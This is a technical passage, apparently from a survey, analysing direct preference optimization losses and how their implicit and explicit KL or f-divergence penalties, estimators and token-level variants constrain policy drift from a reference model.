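Training starts at the reference policy, where m = 0. For small m, a Taylor expansion gives

g(m) ≈ g(0) + g′(0) m + ½ g″(0) m².

Substituting m = βρ and averaging over the pairs turns this into

average loss ≈ g(0) + g′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ g″(0) β² E[ρ²].

The term with E[ρ] is the preference term. Since g′(0) is negative, it falls as the policy raises the odds of preferred responses over rejected ones. The term with E[ρ²] is a squared penalty, which is zero when the policy keeps the reference policy's odds within every pair and grows as the policy's odds move away from them in either direction.

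For DPO, g′(0) = −½ and g″(0) = ¼, so the loss on one pair is about log 2 − ½βρ + ⅛β²ρ². At m = βρ = 1, this approximation gives 0.318, and the exact loss is 0.313.

Completing the square turns the expansion into a multiple of (β′ρ − 1)² plus a constant, with

β′ = β g″(0)/∣g′(0)∣.

This is the IPO loss with a rescaled penalty strength. DPO at β = 0.2 therefore starts out like IPO at β = 0.1.

Tang and colleagues describe the approximation as valid when ρ is small, meaning that the policy has not moved far from the reference policy. But the expansion is in βρ, so a large β can make it inaccurate even then. With ρ = 0.1 and β = 100, the expansion gives a DPO loss of 8.2, but the true loss is 0.00005.

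### How the tail of the loss sets β

At larger margins, the effect depends on the tail of g. The squared loss rises again beyond m = 1, so its gradient pulls the two log ratios back together. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are flat beyond that point, so the pair no longer contributes to the gradient. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep falling, but their gradients shrink, which slows the growth of ρ without reversing it.

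Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-response example from the paper that introduced IPO. Response 1 always beats 2 and 3, response 2 always beats 3, and the reference policy is uniform. At β = 1, training with any of the three losses with falling tails converges to a policy that always gives response 1. Minimizing the squared loss instead gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, and training with the hinge loss stops at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

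Disagreement among annotators also limits the margin, even under the logistic loss. To reach the same ρ as IPO, DPO needs a β about 2.0 times as high when annotators split 60/40 and 2.7 times as high when they split 90/10. When they all agree, no finite β is enough. If a dataset has one label per pair and the model can memorize it, the labels are effectively unanimous, so the factor of two from the expansion is best read as a minimum correction. The expansion gives no correction for the hinge loss because its second derivative at zero is zero.

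A factor of two in β can matter a great deal. In the DPO experiments of *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Tulu-2-7B scored 8.50 on AlpacaEval 2 before training and 10.46 after training at β = 0.02. At β = 0.01 it scored only 7.86, and at 0.005 its output degenerated. Using the same β with a different loss could easily cause a similar drop.

### The same penalty on different samples

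The squared penalty has a close relation to reverse KL. The gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) is

E_(y∼π)[ log u(y) ∇log π(y) ].

Let ρ be the difference between the log ratios of two responses drawn independently from the policy. With the samples held fixed, the gradient of ½ρ² is ρ∇ρ, which expands into four terms. The two cross terms average to zero because ∇log π has mean zero under π, and each of the other two averages to the KL gradient. Reverse KL therefore has the same gradient as the average of ¼ρ² over the policy's own samples. Tang and colleagues give ½ρ² instead, because of a stray factor of ½ in their derivation, but the constant does not affect their argument.

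Both penalties thus shrink squared differences between log ratios. Reverse KL does so on samples from the current policy, and an offline loss does so on the responses in the dataset. If the dataset came from the reference policy and the trained policy is still close to it, KL and the average of ¼ρ² both equal about half the variance of log u. As the policy moves away from the reference, its samples resemble the dataset less, and the offline penalty covers less of what the model would generate.

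Lowering the squared penalty does not always lower the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues built an example from mixtures of Gaussians in which the penalty has several minima far from the reference policy. But training starts at the reference policy, where the penalty and the KL divergence agree best.

### Responses the dataset lacks

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset compares only A with B, with an even split of labels. Every policy that makes A and B equally likely has ρ = 0 and reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. The reference itself is one such policy, and another gives C a probability of 0.99, with a reverse KL of 2.2 nats from the reference.

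*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* proves that conflicting preferences of this kind leave infinitely many minima that put weight on responses outside the data. Its toy experiment trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two paths through a tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. IPO's upward tail did not prevent this, since it acts only on the ρ of recorded pairs.

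A policy can have accurate implied rewards on every covered response and still put most of its probability on uncovered ones. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) considers a policy whose implied rewards on covered responses are all too low by a small amount δ. Each covered response then has e^(−δ/β) times its optimal probability, and the remaining probability goes to responses that the reference policy does not cover. With δ = β = 0.1, these uncovered responses receive 63% of the probability.

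In their proof, the reference policy gives the uncovered responses zero probability, so the reverse KL is infinite. For a softmax model, the KL is finite but can be very large. For example, if the covered responses have equal rewards and the uncovered one has reference probability e^(−100), the KL exceeds 60 nats.

RLHF limits how far the optimal policy can drift from the reference policy. If the learned reward stays between −R and R, the optimal policy's reverse KL is at most 2R/β, because it must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this gives a loose bound of 20 nats. Song and colleagues point out that a bounded KL still allows very large density ratios on individual responses.

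The dataset also shapes the reward itself. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that DPO's solution minimizes

KL(π‖π_w) − KL(π‖π_l) + β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of winning and losing responses. Rearranged, this is a reverse KL penalty with reward log(π_w/π_l). A response that never appears has no such reward, because both probabilities are zero. The formula is exact when winners and losers occur independently of each other, which real pairs only approximate.

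Changing the generator in f-DPO does not remove the gap. Near the reference policy, the f-DPO margin is about β f″(1) ρ, so the hidden penalty is the same squared term with a different strength. Further away, the infinite slope of forward KL at zero can keep a response's probability from falling to zero only if that response appears in a pair.

These arguments all concern what the losses permit, but a neural network also generalizes from the responses it sees, sometimes in the right direction. Song and colleagues give a linear-model example where the best response is missing from the data, and DPO can still raise its probability while lowering the probabilities of both recorded responses.

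### GPO's experiments

Tang and colleagues tested their analysis on summarization, using encoder-decoder models from the T5X family. Their appendix lists the "Large" model at 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. In each run they fixed g and β, started from the reference policy, and tracked the KL and the squared penalty on the dataset over 20,000 steps.

Under the squared loss with a large β, the KL and the penalty rose together. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL poorly. In the region where they rose together, the KL ran from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty, averaged as ½ρ², from about 0.03 to 3. Both ranges span a factor of about 100, so the KL was about ten times larger but not far more variable in relative terms, contrary to Tang and colleagues' reading. For small policy changes and pairs sampled from the reference policy, the KL should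 be about half the penalty. The excess suggests that much of the drift happened in text unlike the dataset's, although a KL of 32 is well outside the range where this approximation holds.

They then measured quality in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. This model relabelled the dataset and later compared each trained policy's summaries with those of a fixed strong policy on 256 prompts. For all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew, with peaks of similar height at similar KL values.

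They came at different values of β, about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. This gap is wider than the factor of two in the expansion, as would be expected if the preference model's labels were close to unanimous. At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses gave the lowest median KL, followed by the hinge loss and then the other three. This order follows the tails of the losses rather than their curvature at zero, since the exponential loss has the same curvature ratio at zero as the squared loss but gave a KL about as high as DPO's.

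In tests that used human labels and had a PaLM-2 model judge 2,000 summaries, almost every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1. The losses performed about equally well at β = 0.1, so choosing β well mattered more than which loss was used.

### Drift in trained models

A given β does not determine how far the policy moves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models of three sizes at seven values of β, and the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the 6.9-billion-parameter model at the same settings. IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO and SLiC for equal β, and the largest IPO model showed almost no over-optimization. The rescaling accounts for part of IPO's advantage, since equal β gives IPO the stronger penalty.

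The validation loss does not show the drift either. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compared two DPO runs on the HelpSteer3 dataset, one at β = 0.1 and the other at β = 0.05 with twice the learning rate. Their validation losses agreed to three decimals, but by the sixth epoch the KL was about ten times as large at the smaller β. Equal margins at half the β require twice the ρ, which would mean four times the KL near the reference policy. The rest of the gap may reflect drift beyond the data, though the tenfold ratio comes from a single seed and has a small denominator.

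Measurements on recorded responses can make drift look limited. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adds a supervised loss to length-normalized DPO and reports that KL per token rose from 0.022 to 0.083 and then levelled off, while the margin kept growing. These figures are averages over eight seeds, but they come only from reference completions for an extraction task, and the paper warns that drift on other tasks may be larger.

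*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls steadily during DPO, and concluded that the lost probability moves to responses outside the data. The drop alone does not show whether those responses are better or worse. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives clearer evidence of harm. At low β, DPO models failed to keep the required output format on unfamiliar prompts. Models trained with reinforcement learning avoided this failure, but their training also gave malformed outputs a reward of −1, so their success can't be attributed to the KL penalty alone.

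The direct remedy is to measure the KL where it counts. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty, estimated from the policy's own unlabelled samples. It needs no reward model, though sampling adds cost. On summaries of at most 53 tokens, they obtained these averages over three seeds:

| Model | Method | Reverse KL | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
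|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

A KL of 44.9 over at most 53 tokens is at least 0.85 nats per token, roughly ten times the plateau in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, though the models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. HyPO also helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% before training to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but was nearly unchanged at 8.09 with HyPO.

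*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) does the same in another preference method, taking preferences from recorded pairs and estimating the reverse KL from fresh samples.

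## Policy gradients for arbitrary f-divergences

Offline losses constrain the policy only on recorded responses. A method that samples from the policy during training can constrain any response the policy generates, but it must estimate the gradient of the divergence from those samples. Go and colleagues derived a formula for this gradient that works for any f-divergence. They use it to fit the policy to a fixed target distribution p, but it also applies to a penalty on divergence from the reference policy.

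### The f-DPG theorem

For a fixed target p, let u = π(y)/p(y). The theorem states that

∇D_f(π, p) = E_(y∼π)[ f′(u) ∇log π(y) ].

The proof starts from the divergence, Σ p(y) f(π(y)/p(y)). Only π depends on the model's parameters, so the chain rule gives the gradient Σ f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇π(y), where the factor p(y) in front of f has cancelled. Substituting ∇π = π ∇log π turns this sum into an average over the policy's own samples. This is useful because the divergence is defined as an average over p, and sampling from p is usually impossible.

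The theorem holds if the policy always gives positive probability to every response that the target does, or if the set of responses with positive probability under the policy stays the same during training. A softmax model meets both conditions. Where p(y) = 0, the ratio u is infinite and f′(u) means the limit of f′ at infinity.

For a fixed reward r, the gradient of the average reward is E_π[r ∇log π]. Reducing the divergence is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient update with −f′(u) as the reward, which Go and colleagues call a pseudo-reward. Unlike a true reward, it changes with the policy, and its average may not show whether the divergence is falling. For forward KL, for example, the pseudo-reward is p/π, whose average under the policy is always 1.

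Their pseudocode has a plus sign in front of f′ in the parameter update, which would increase the divergence. Descent needs a minus sign.

### Four pseudo-rewards

The table shifts each pseudo-reward by a constant so that it is zero where π = p. The last two columns show its value for a response that is 100 times as likely under π as under p, and for one that is 1/100 as likely.

| Fitting divergence | Shifted pseudo-reward | π = 100p | π = p/100 |
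|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | −0.99 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(½(1 + p/π)) | −0.68 | 3.9 |
| Total variation | ½ if π < p, −½ if π > p | −½ | ½ |

The forward KL pseudo-reward is bounded below but not above, and it grows in proportion to p/π, so a single sample with a large ratio can dominate an update. The pseudo-reward's variance is Σ p²/π − 1, which is the chi-squared divergence with the target in the numerator.

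The reverse KL reward is logarithmic in both directions. It is strongly negative for responses that have almost no probability under the target, so the policy avoids them, and Go and colleagues link this to collapse onto part of the target. The Jensen-Shannon reward is bounded below by −log 2 and has no upper bound, but it grows only logarithmically.

Total variation gives each response one of only two weights in the gradient, so no outlier can dominate. But the weights don't shrink as the policy approaches the target. A response that is 1% too likely gets the same weight as one that is 100 times too likely, which makes the updates noisy near the end of training.

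Adding a constant to the pseudo-reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log π averages to zero under the policy. Go and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, a running average of recent pseudo-rewards, to reduce noise. For forward KL, they subtract the exact average, which is 1.

### Targets and their normalizing constants

f-DPG accepts any target of the form p(y) = P(y)/Z, where P is a non-negative weight that the algorithm can compute for each response and Z is the normalizing constant. Go and colleagues use three kinds.

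A binary target has P(y) = π_ref(y) b(y), where b(y) is 1 if the response satisfies a constraint, such as containing a given word, and 0 otherwise. Normalized, this is the reference policy restricted to acceptable responses. Among all distributions that always satisfy the constraint, it has the smallest KL(p‖π_ref), which equals −log Z. One tested word appears in 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's texts, so this KL divergence is 6.9 nats. Minimizing reverse KL doesn't work for a binary target, because a softmax policy always gives some probability to unacceptable responses, which makes the divergence infinite.

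For a reward r, the target is P(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty. Setting r = b gives a softer version of the word constraint. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the weight of responses containing the word by about 22,000. The word that originally appeared in 1 in 1,000 responses then appears in 96% of them, but a word that originally appeared in 8 per million reaches only 15%.

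The third kind constrains the whole distribution rather than individual texts, for example by requiring half of all generated biographies to be about women. The target is P(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Σ λ_i φ_i(y)), where each φ_i measures a feature and the coefficients λ_i are set so that the features have the desired averages. To raise a yes/no feature from 20% of texts to 50%, λ must be log 4, or 1.39. This has the same form as the reward target, with β Σ λ_i φ_i as the reward, except that the coefficients come from the desired averages. If the desired average is 100%, λ goes to infinity and the target becomes binary.

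The constant Z equals E_π[P(y)/π(y)], so each sample from the policy gives an unbiased estimate P(y)/π(y). This is importance sampling, and f-DPG averages the estimates over all samples since training began. For the word that occurs 8 times per million, getting the first sample with a nonzero P would take about 125,000 draws from the reference policy on average. In an ablation, Go and colleagues found that the estimates converged to the true Z.

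How much an error in Z matters depends on the divergence:

- Under reverse KL, log Z is a constant that the baseline absorbs, so the method doesn't need Z at all.
- Under forward KL, an error in Z multiplies the average gradient by a constant, like a change in the learning rate.
- Under Jensen-Shannon, an error changes the relative size of the pseudo-rewards, but the optimum stays at p because f is strictly convex.
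- Under total variation, an error can stop training early. If the estimate is twice the true Z, every response with π > p/2 has a pseudo-reward of −½. Once that includes all responses, the average gradient is zero, even though the policy may still be far from the target.

The running average of P/π estimates only a multiplicative constant. It therefore cannot estimate λ in the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty, π_ref β/(λ − r), because λ is a term in the denominator and cannot be factored out. All three of Go and colleagues' targets avoid this problem because they minimize KL(p‖π_ref) for a given constraint or reward.

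### Two older methods as special cases

Combining the reverse KL fit with the reward target gives f′(u) = 1 + log(π/π_ref) − r/β + log Z. The constants average out of the gradient, leaving

∇KL(π‖p) = −(1/β) E_π[ (r − β log(π/π_ref)) ∇log π ].

Apart from the factor 1/β, following this gradient downhill is the usual update for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

For forward KL, the theorem gives the gradient −E_π[(p/π) ∇log π]. This is distributional policy gradient (DPG), a 2019 method that earlier work had applied to binary and distributional targets.

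### An f-divergence penalty inside the reward

For a penalty, the reference policy takes the place of p, so from here on u = π/π_ref. The gradient of the penalized objective is then

E_π[ (r − β f′(u)) ∇log π ].

The expression in brackets is the marginal gain from the stationarity condition. At the optimum it equals λ for every response, so the gradient is zero. The theorem thus shows that β f′(u) is the term to subtract from the reward.

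Wang and colleagues used a different expression in the baselines they compared with f-DPO. These baselines use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. PPO also trains a value function, a network that predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished response. In the version they call PPO (reward), the reward for each sample is r minus β times that sample's contribution to the divergence. Since the samples come from π and not from π_ref, the contribution is f(u)/u, which equals log u for reverse KL and −(log u)/u for forward KL. Their main text gives f(u) instead, which does not average to the divergence under π, but the formulas in their appendix are correct.

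Training was unstable with the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties, which Wang and colleagues attribute to large penalty values. If the policy has cut a response to a hundredth of its reference probability (u = 1/100), the contribution is 460 for forward KL, 64 for Jensen-Shannon and −4.6 for reverse KL. Such samples are also rare, since the average of 1/u under the policy is 1 and so at most 1% of samples can have u below 1/100. The value function therefore has to fit occasional, very large penalties that it can hardly predict.

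A second problem, which Wang and colleagues do not discuss, follows from the theorem. PPO treats the reward as fixed, but f(u)/u depends on the policy. The next table compares the contribution with the penalty that the theorem requires, shifted to be zero at u = 1.

| Penalty | f(u)/u at u = 1/10 | f(u)/u at u = 10 | Required at u = 1/10 | Required at u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −2.3 | 2.3 | −2.3 | 2.3 |
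| Jensen-Shannon | 4.3 | 0.43 | −1.7 | 0.60 |
| Forward KL | 23 | −0.23 | −9.0 | 0.90 |

For reverse KL the two agree up to a constant. For forward KL and Jensen-Shannon they have opposite signs at u = 1/10. A response that has lost nine-tenths of its probability should get a bonus that restores that probability, but under forward KL it gets a penalty of 23β. PPO then makes the response even less likely, which increases the penalty further.

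Subtracting β f′(u) would correct the direction of both the Jensen-Shannon and forward KL penalties. It would also shrink the Jensen-Shannon term at u = 1/100, from a penalty of 64β to a bonus of 3.9β. The forward KL bonus would reach 99β there, so the value function would still have to fit large spikes. Wang and colleagues did not test this version.

### The penalty in the loss

The second version, PPO (loss), uses PPO to optimize only the reward and reduces the divergence in a separate gradient step, so the penalty no longer enters the value function's training targets. On film reviews, this version gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than PPO (reward) for forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences, although f-DPO did better than both.

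The gradient step needs an estimate of the divergence, and Wang and colleagues use a low-variance formula from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For an f-divergence written as an average of f(u) over samples from the distribution in the denominator, the estimate from one sample is

f(u) − f′(1)(u − 1).

The subtracted term averages to zero because u averages to 1, so the estimate stays unbiased. The estimate is never negative because it is the height of a convex curve above its tangent at u = 1. PPO samples from the policy, so the policy must be in the denominator, and the formula uses t = π_ref/π with the generator g(t) = t f(1/t). This generator is −log t for reverse KL and t log t for forward KL. The low-variance estimate of reverse KL is therefore t − 1 − log t.

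Schulman compared the low-variance estimate with the plain one, −log t, on two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart, whose KL divergence is 0.005. The standard deviation of the plain estimate was 20 times the true value, and that of the low-variance estimate was 1.42 times. To reach a standard error of 10%, the plain estimate needs about 40,000 samples and the low-variance one about 200. With the means 1 apart, the advantage almost disappears, with standard deviations of 2 and 1.7 times the true value. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that plain sampling can even give a negative estimate of the KL divergence for language models, and proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average.

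### Accurate estimates with the wrong gradient

An accurate estimate of a divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient. If h is the estimate for one sample, then

∇E_π[h] = E_π[∇h] + E_π[h ∇log π].

The first term comes from the change in the estimate, and the second from the change in how often the policy samples each response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that automatic differentiation of an estimate in the loss keeps only the first term, while adding the estimate to the reward keeps only the second. The next table gives the result for three estimates of reverse KL, with each response treated as a single outcome.

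| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| log u | Correct | Zero on average, so no penalty |
| log u + 1/u − 1 | Reverse KL gradient minus forward KL gradient | Forward KL gradient |
| ½(log u)² | Incorrect | Correct |

Placing the low-variance estimate in the reward reduces reverse KL but increases forward KL. Close to the reference policy, the two effects nearly cancel, so the penalty barely restrains the policy. Further away, the penalty lowers the probability of responses that the policy has already made unlikely. This is the same fault as in PPO (reward) with a forward KL penalty, and Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse with this placement at every β they tried in their main experiments.

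When used in the loss, the low-variance estimate trains the policy towards the forward KL optimum. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, confirmed this in small problems where they could compute both optimal policies. The penalty restrains the policy only through the correction term 1/u − 1, which is included only to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by a constant leaves the estimated divergence unbiased but scales the effective penalty by the same constant. They found this loss in open-source libraries, including TRL, and in published pseudocode for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Some training runs described as using a reverse KL penalty have therefore used something closer to forward KL.

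Conversely, the squared estimate's value is biased (by 25% in Schulman's example with means 1 apart), but its derivative, log u ∇log π, averages to the reverse KL gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the same results for the low-variance and squared estimates.

The same reasoning applies to other divergences. With the low-variance estimate in the loss, the effective slope of the penalty is −t(g′(t) − g′(1)). Since g′ increases with t, this slope is negative for responses that have become less likely and positive for those that have become more likely. The gradient step therefore always pulls the policy back towards the reference, which may help explain why PPO (loss) was more stable.

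But if Wang and colleagues differentiated the estimate on policy samples in the usual way, the run they labeled reverse KL had a forward KL penalty, and the run they labeled forward KL had a penalty with slope (log u)/u, which weakens once a response's probability exceeds e times its reference probability. The two versions of PPO would then differ in the penalty itself as well as in where it enters training.

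## Penalizing whole responses or single tokens

The penalties so far compare the probabilities of whole responses. Because a language model generates one token at a time, a penalty can also compare the two policies' next-token distributions at each position. The per-token terms add up to the whole-response penalty under reverse KL, but not under most other f-divergences, where the difference grows with response length.

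### The chain rule

Let u_t be the policy's probability of token t divided by the reference policy's, both given the preceding text y_<t. The product of these ratios is u, so log u is the sum of the log u_t. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t E_(y_<t∼π)[ KL(π(·|y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|y_<t)) ].

The KL of a whole response is therefore the expected sum of its per-token KLs. The same rule holds for forward KL, except that the preceding text comes from the reference policy. *Fuzzy Speculative Decoding for a Tunable Accuracy-Runtime Tradeoff* (2025) uses the rule to turn a limit on each token's KL into a limit for the whole response. For example, if each token's KL is at most 0.05 nats, the KL of a 200-token response is at most 10 nats.

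The rule also helps with estimation. The softmax output contains the full next-token distribution, so each per-token KL can be computed without sampling the next token. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a token-wise KL as its regularizer and reports that the benefit of lower variance outweighed the bias of the estimate.

The rule works because the logarithm turns a product of ratios into a sum. Chi-squared does not add up this way. For independent tokens, the values of 1 + χ² multiply, so 200 tokens with a χ² of 0.01 each have a per-token sum of 2 but a whole-response value of 6.3. With Jensen-Shannon, the whole-response value is instead smaller than the per-token sum. Under the f-DPO generator, it cannot exceed 1.39, while the per-token values could add up to 277 over 200 tokens.

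*f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proves that the whole-response Jensen-Shannon divergence splits exactly into step-wise terms, which compare the teacher and the student with a mixture of the two. For the split to be exact, the mixture must average the probabilities of whole responses, so its next-token distribution gives more weight to whichever model gave the preceding text a higher probability. The terms therefore differ from ordinary per-token Jensen-Shannon divergences, which weight the two models equally at every position. For total variation, the paper proves only that step-wise terms give an upper bound.

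### Ten nats over 200 tokens

Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.05 nats, making each token about 5% more probable. The response's log-ratio is then 10, and its ratio is about 22,000. The table compares the implied reward f′(u) with the sum of f′(u_t) over the tokens, for β = 1 and the f-DPO generators, shifted so that f′(1) = 0. The last two columns show the same comparison when each token's log-probability falls by 0.05 nats.

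| Penalty | Rise, whole response | Rise, summed over tokens | Fall, whole response | Fall, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.69 | 4.9 | −9.3 | −5.1 |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | 1.99 | 9.9 | −295 | −10.1 |
| Forward KL | 1.00 | 9.8 | −22,025 | −10.3 |

Because f′ is bounded above for Jensen-Shannon, the whole-response reward has saturated at log 2. The per-token reward is about 0.025 for each token, far below that limit, and sums to 4.9. All four penalties imply nearly the same reward when summed over tokens, apart from the factor of ½ in the scale of the Jensen-Shannon generator. With per-token penalties, the choice of divergence therefore matters mainly for tokens whose probability changes a lot.

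Saturation also slows learning. Under the whole-response Jensen-Shannon penalty, the gradient weight 1/(1 + u) drops from 0.5 to 0.00005 in this example. All 200 tokens share that weight, including any that training has not yet made more likely, so the loss has almost stopped raising the probability of the preferred response. In the per-token version, each token has its own weight, 1/(1 + u_t), which is still 0.49.

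Longer responses saturate after smaller changes per token. The whole-response weight falls to a tenth of its starting value when the log-ratio reaches 2.9, which takes an average of 0.15 nats per token in a 20-token response but only 0.015 in a 200-token one. So if a dataset's answers vary widely in length, the model would learn from the short and long preferred answers at different rates.

### Extreme shifts on a few tokens

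DPO's margin depends only on the total log-ratio, so a fall of 10 nats on one token has the same effect as a fall of 0.05 nats on each of 200 tokens. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* compared token probabilities before and after DPO training of Mistral-7B. Token probabilities generally fell, but a small group of tokens changed far more than the rest. Some average log-probability differences reached −10, a reduction by a factor of 22,000, and large differences became more common as β decreased.

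Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token's probability fell the most. At β = 0.01, the average answer grew from 205 to 359 tokens. The paper concludes that a sequence-level KL constraint does not effectively prevent extreme changes to individual tokens.

Computing reverse KL token by token would not fix this, because the chain rule gives the same total. Either way, reverse KL gives little weight to tokens that the policy has stopped writing. Suppose the reference policy ends a response at some position with probability 1%, and training divides that probability by 22,000. The reverse KL at that position is only 0.010 nats, while the forward KL is 0.090.

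### Token-level DPO

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduce TDPO, which adds per-token forward KL terms to the DPO loss. They had found that in DPO runs on film reviews, KL grew faster along the rejected responses than along the preferred ones, and they wanted to control that gap.

They treat each prefix s, meaning the prompt and the text so far, as a state and the next token z as an action. Q_ref(s, z) is the expected total future reward if the model writes z and the reference policy writes the rest. V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref over the reference policy's next tokens, and the advantage is A_ref = Q_ref − V_ref. For each prefix in the dataset, the objective is

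maximize over π: E_(z∼π(·|s))[ A_ref(s, z) ] − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)).

The penalty is still reverse KL. The optimal policy is π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) · e^(Q_ref(s,z)/β) / Z(s), which gives

Q_ref(s, z) = β log(π*(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)) + β log Z(s).

DPO's normalizer cancels because the two responses share a prompt. With a token-level penalty, every prefix s has its own normalizer Z(s). Once the responses differ in a token, the prefixes that follow differ too, so the sums of log Z(s) for the two responses no longer match and don't cancel.

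Zeng and colleagues remove Z(s) by using the advantage. Averaging the last equation under the reference policy gives V_ref(s) = β log Z(s) − β KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s)). Subtracting it cancels Z(s) at each position:

A_ref(s, z) = β log(π*(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)) + β KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s)).

If a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, the advantages along it add up to that reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Up to that constant, the implied reward is therefore β(log u + K), where K is the sum of the forward KLs at the positions of the response. The penalty is still the reverse KL, and the forward KL comes from averaging over the reference policy's tokens.

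TDPO's optimal policy differs from DPO's even though both objectives use reverse KL, because TDPO computes each token's value as if the reference policy would write the rest. Suppose responses have two tokens, the reference policy chooses each token 50/50, and β = 1. Responses starting with A have reward 2 or 0, depending on the second token, and those starting with B always have reward 1. Both openings have an average reward of 1 under the reference policy, so TDPO's optimal policy chooses A 50% of the time. DPO's optimal policy chooses A 61% of the time, because that policy also favours the better second token. In DPO's objective, the value of each prefix includes the trained policy's later choices, and the per-position normalizers then cancel along the response.

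TDPO has two variants. TDPO₁ uses the implied reward directly, so its margin is

m₁ = βρ − β(K_l − K_w),

where βρ is the DPO margin and K_w and K_l are the forward KL sums for the preferred and rejected responses. Increasing this margin lowers K_l but also raises K_w, which encourages drift along the preferred response. TDPO₂ therefore treats K_w as a constant when computing gradients and multiplies the whole KL term by a coefficient, set to 0.5 in the main experiments. The change limits drift directly on the rejected response, but the loss no longer follows exactly from the token-level objective.

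The first experiment used GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. At a given KL, both variants earned more reward than DPO, and TDPO₂ did best. Coefficients of 1 or more made the reward harder to improve. Zeng and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They measured accuracy against the preferred answers in the test set and diversity as the entropy of 25 sampled responses.

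| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.33% | 4.915 |

TDPO₁ matches the entropy of f-DPO with forward KL while keeping DPO's accuracy, and TDPO₂ improves both measures. TDPO₂ also had the highest win rate when GPT-4 compared the models' answers on MT-Bench. However, the paper gives β = 0.1 as its default and reports no sweep over β for this comparison. DPO with a larger β might recover some of the lost diversity.

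*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu et al., 2025) adds a similar term when training models that describe images. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, removing the term raised the share of responses mentioning nonexistent objects from 4.9% to 6.1%, while DPO's share was 11.0%. Removing either of the other two added components raised it to at least 8.6%. However, minimizing the loss as printed would increase K_l, the opposite of what TDPO₂ does, so the result only weakly supports TDPO's penalty unless the code uses the other sign.

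### A different penalty strength for each token

Later methods keep reverse KL but vary its strength from token to token. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, first train a model with DPO and use its token-level log-ratios, multiplied by β, as rewards r̂_t. They then train a new policy with the margin

m = Σ_w β(1 + αr̂_t) log u_t − Σ_l β(1 − αr̂_t) log u_t,

where the sums run over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses and α is a positive constant, unrelated to the α-divergences. The loss thus gives more weight to preferred-response tokens that DPO made likelier and to rejected-response tokens that it made less likely.

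The per-token normalizers remain here too. Zhu and colleagues drop them because they do not depend on the policy and the sigmoid is increasing, so dropping them does not change the direction of improvement for a single pair. But the dropped term varies between pairs, which changes the optimum when annotators disagree. If annotators split 70/30 and the dropped term is 1, the remaining margin should be −0.15, but the simplified loss moves it to 0.85.

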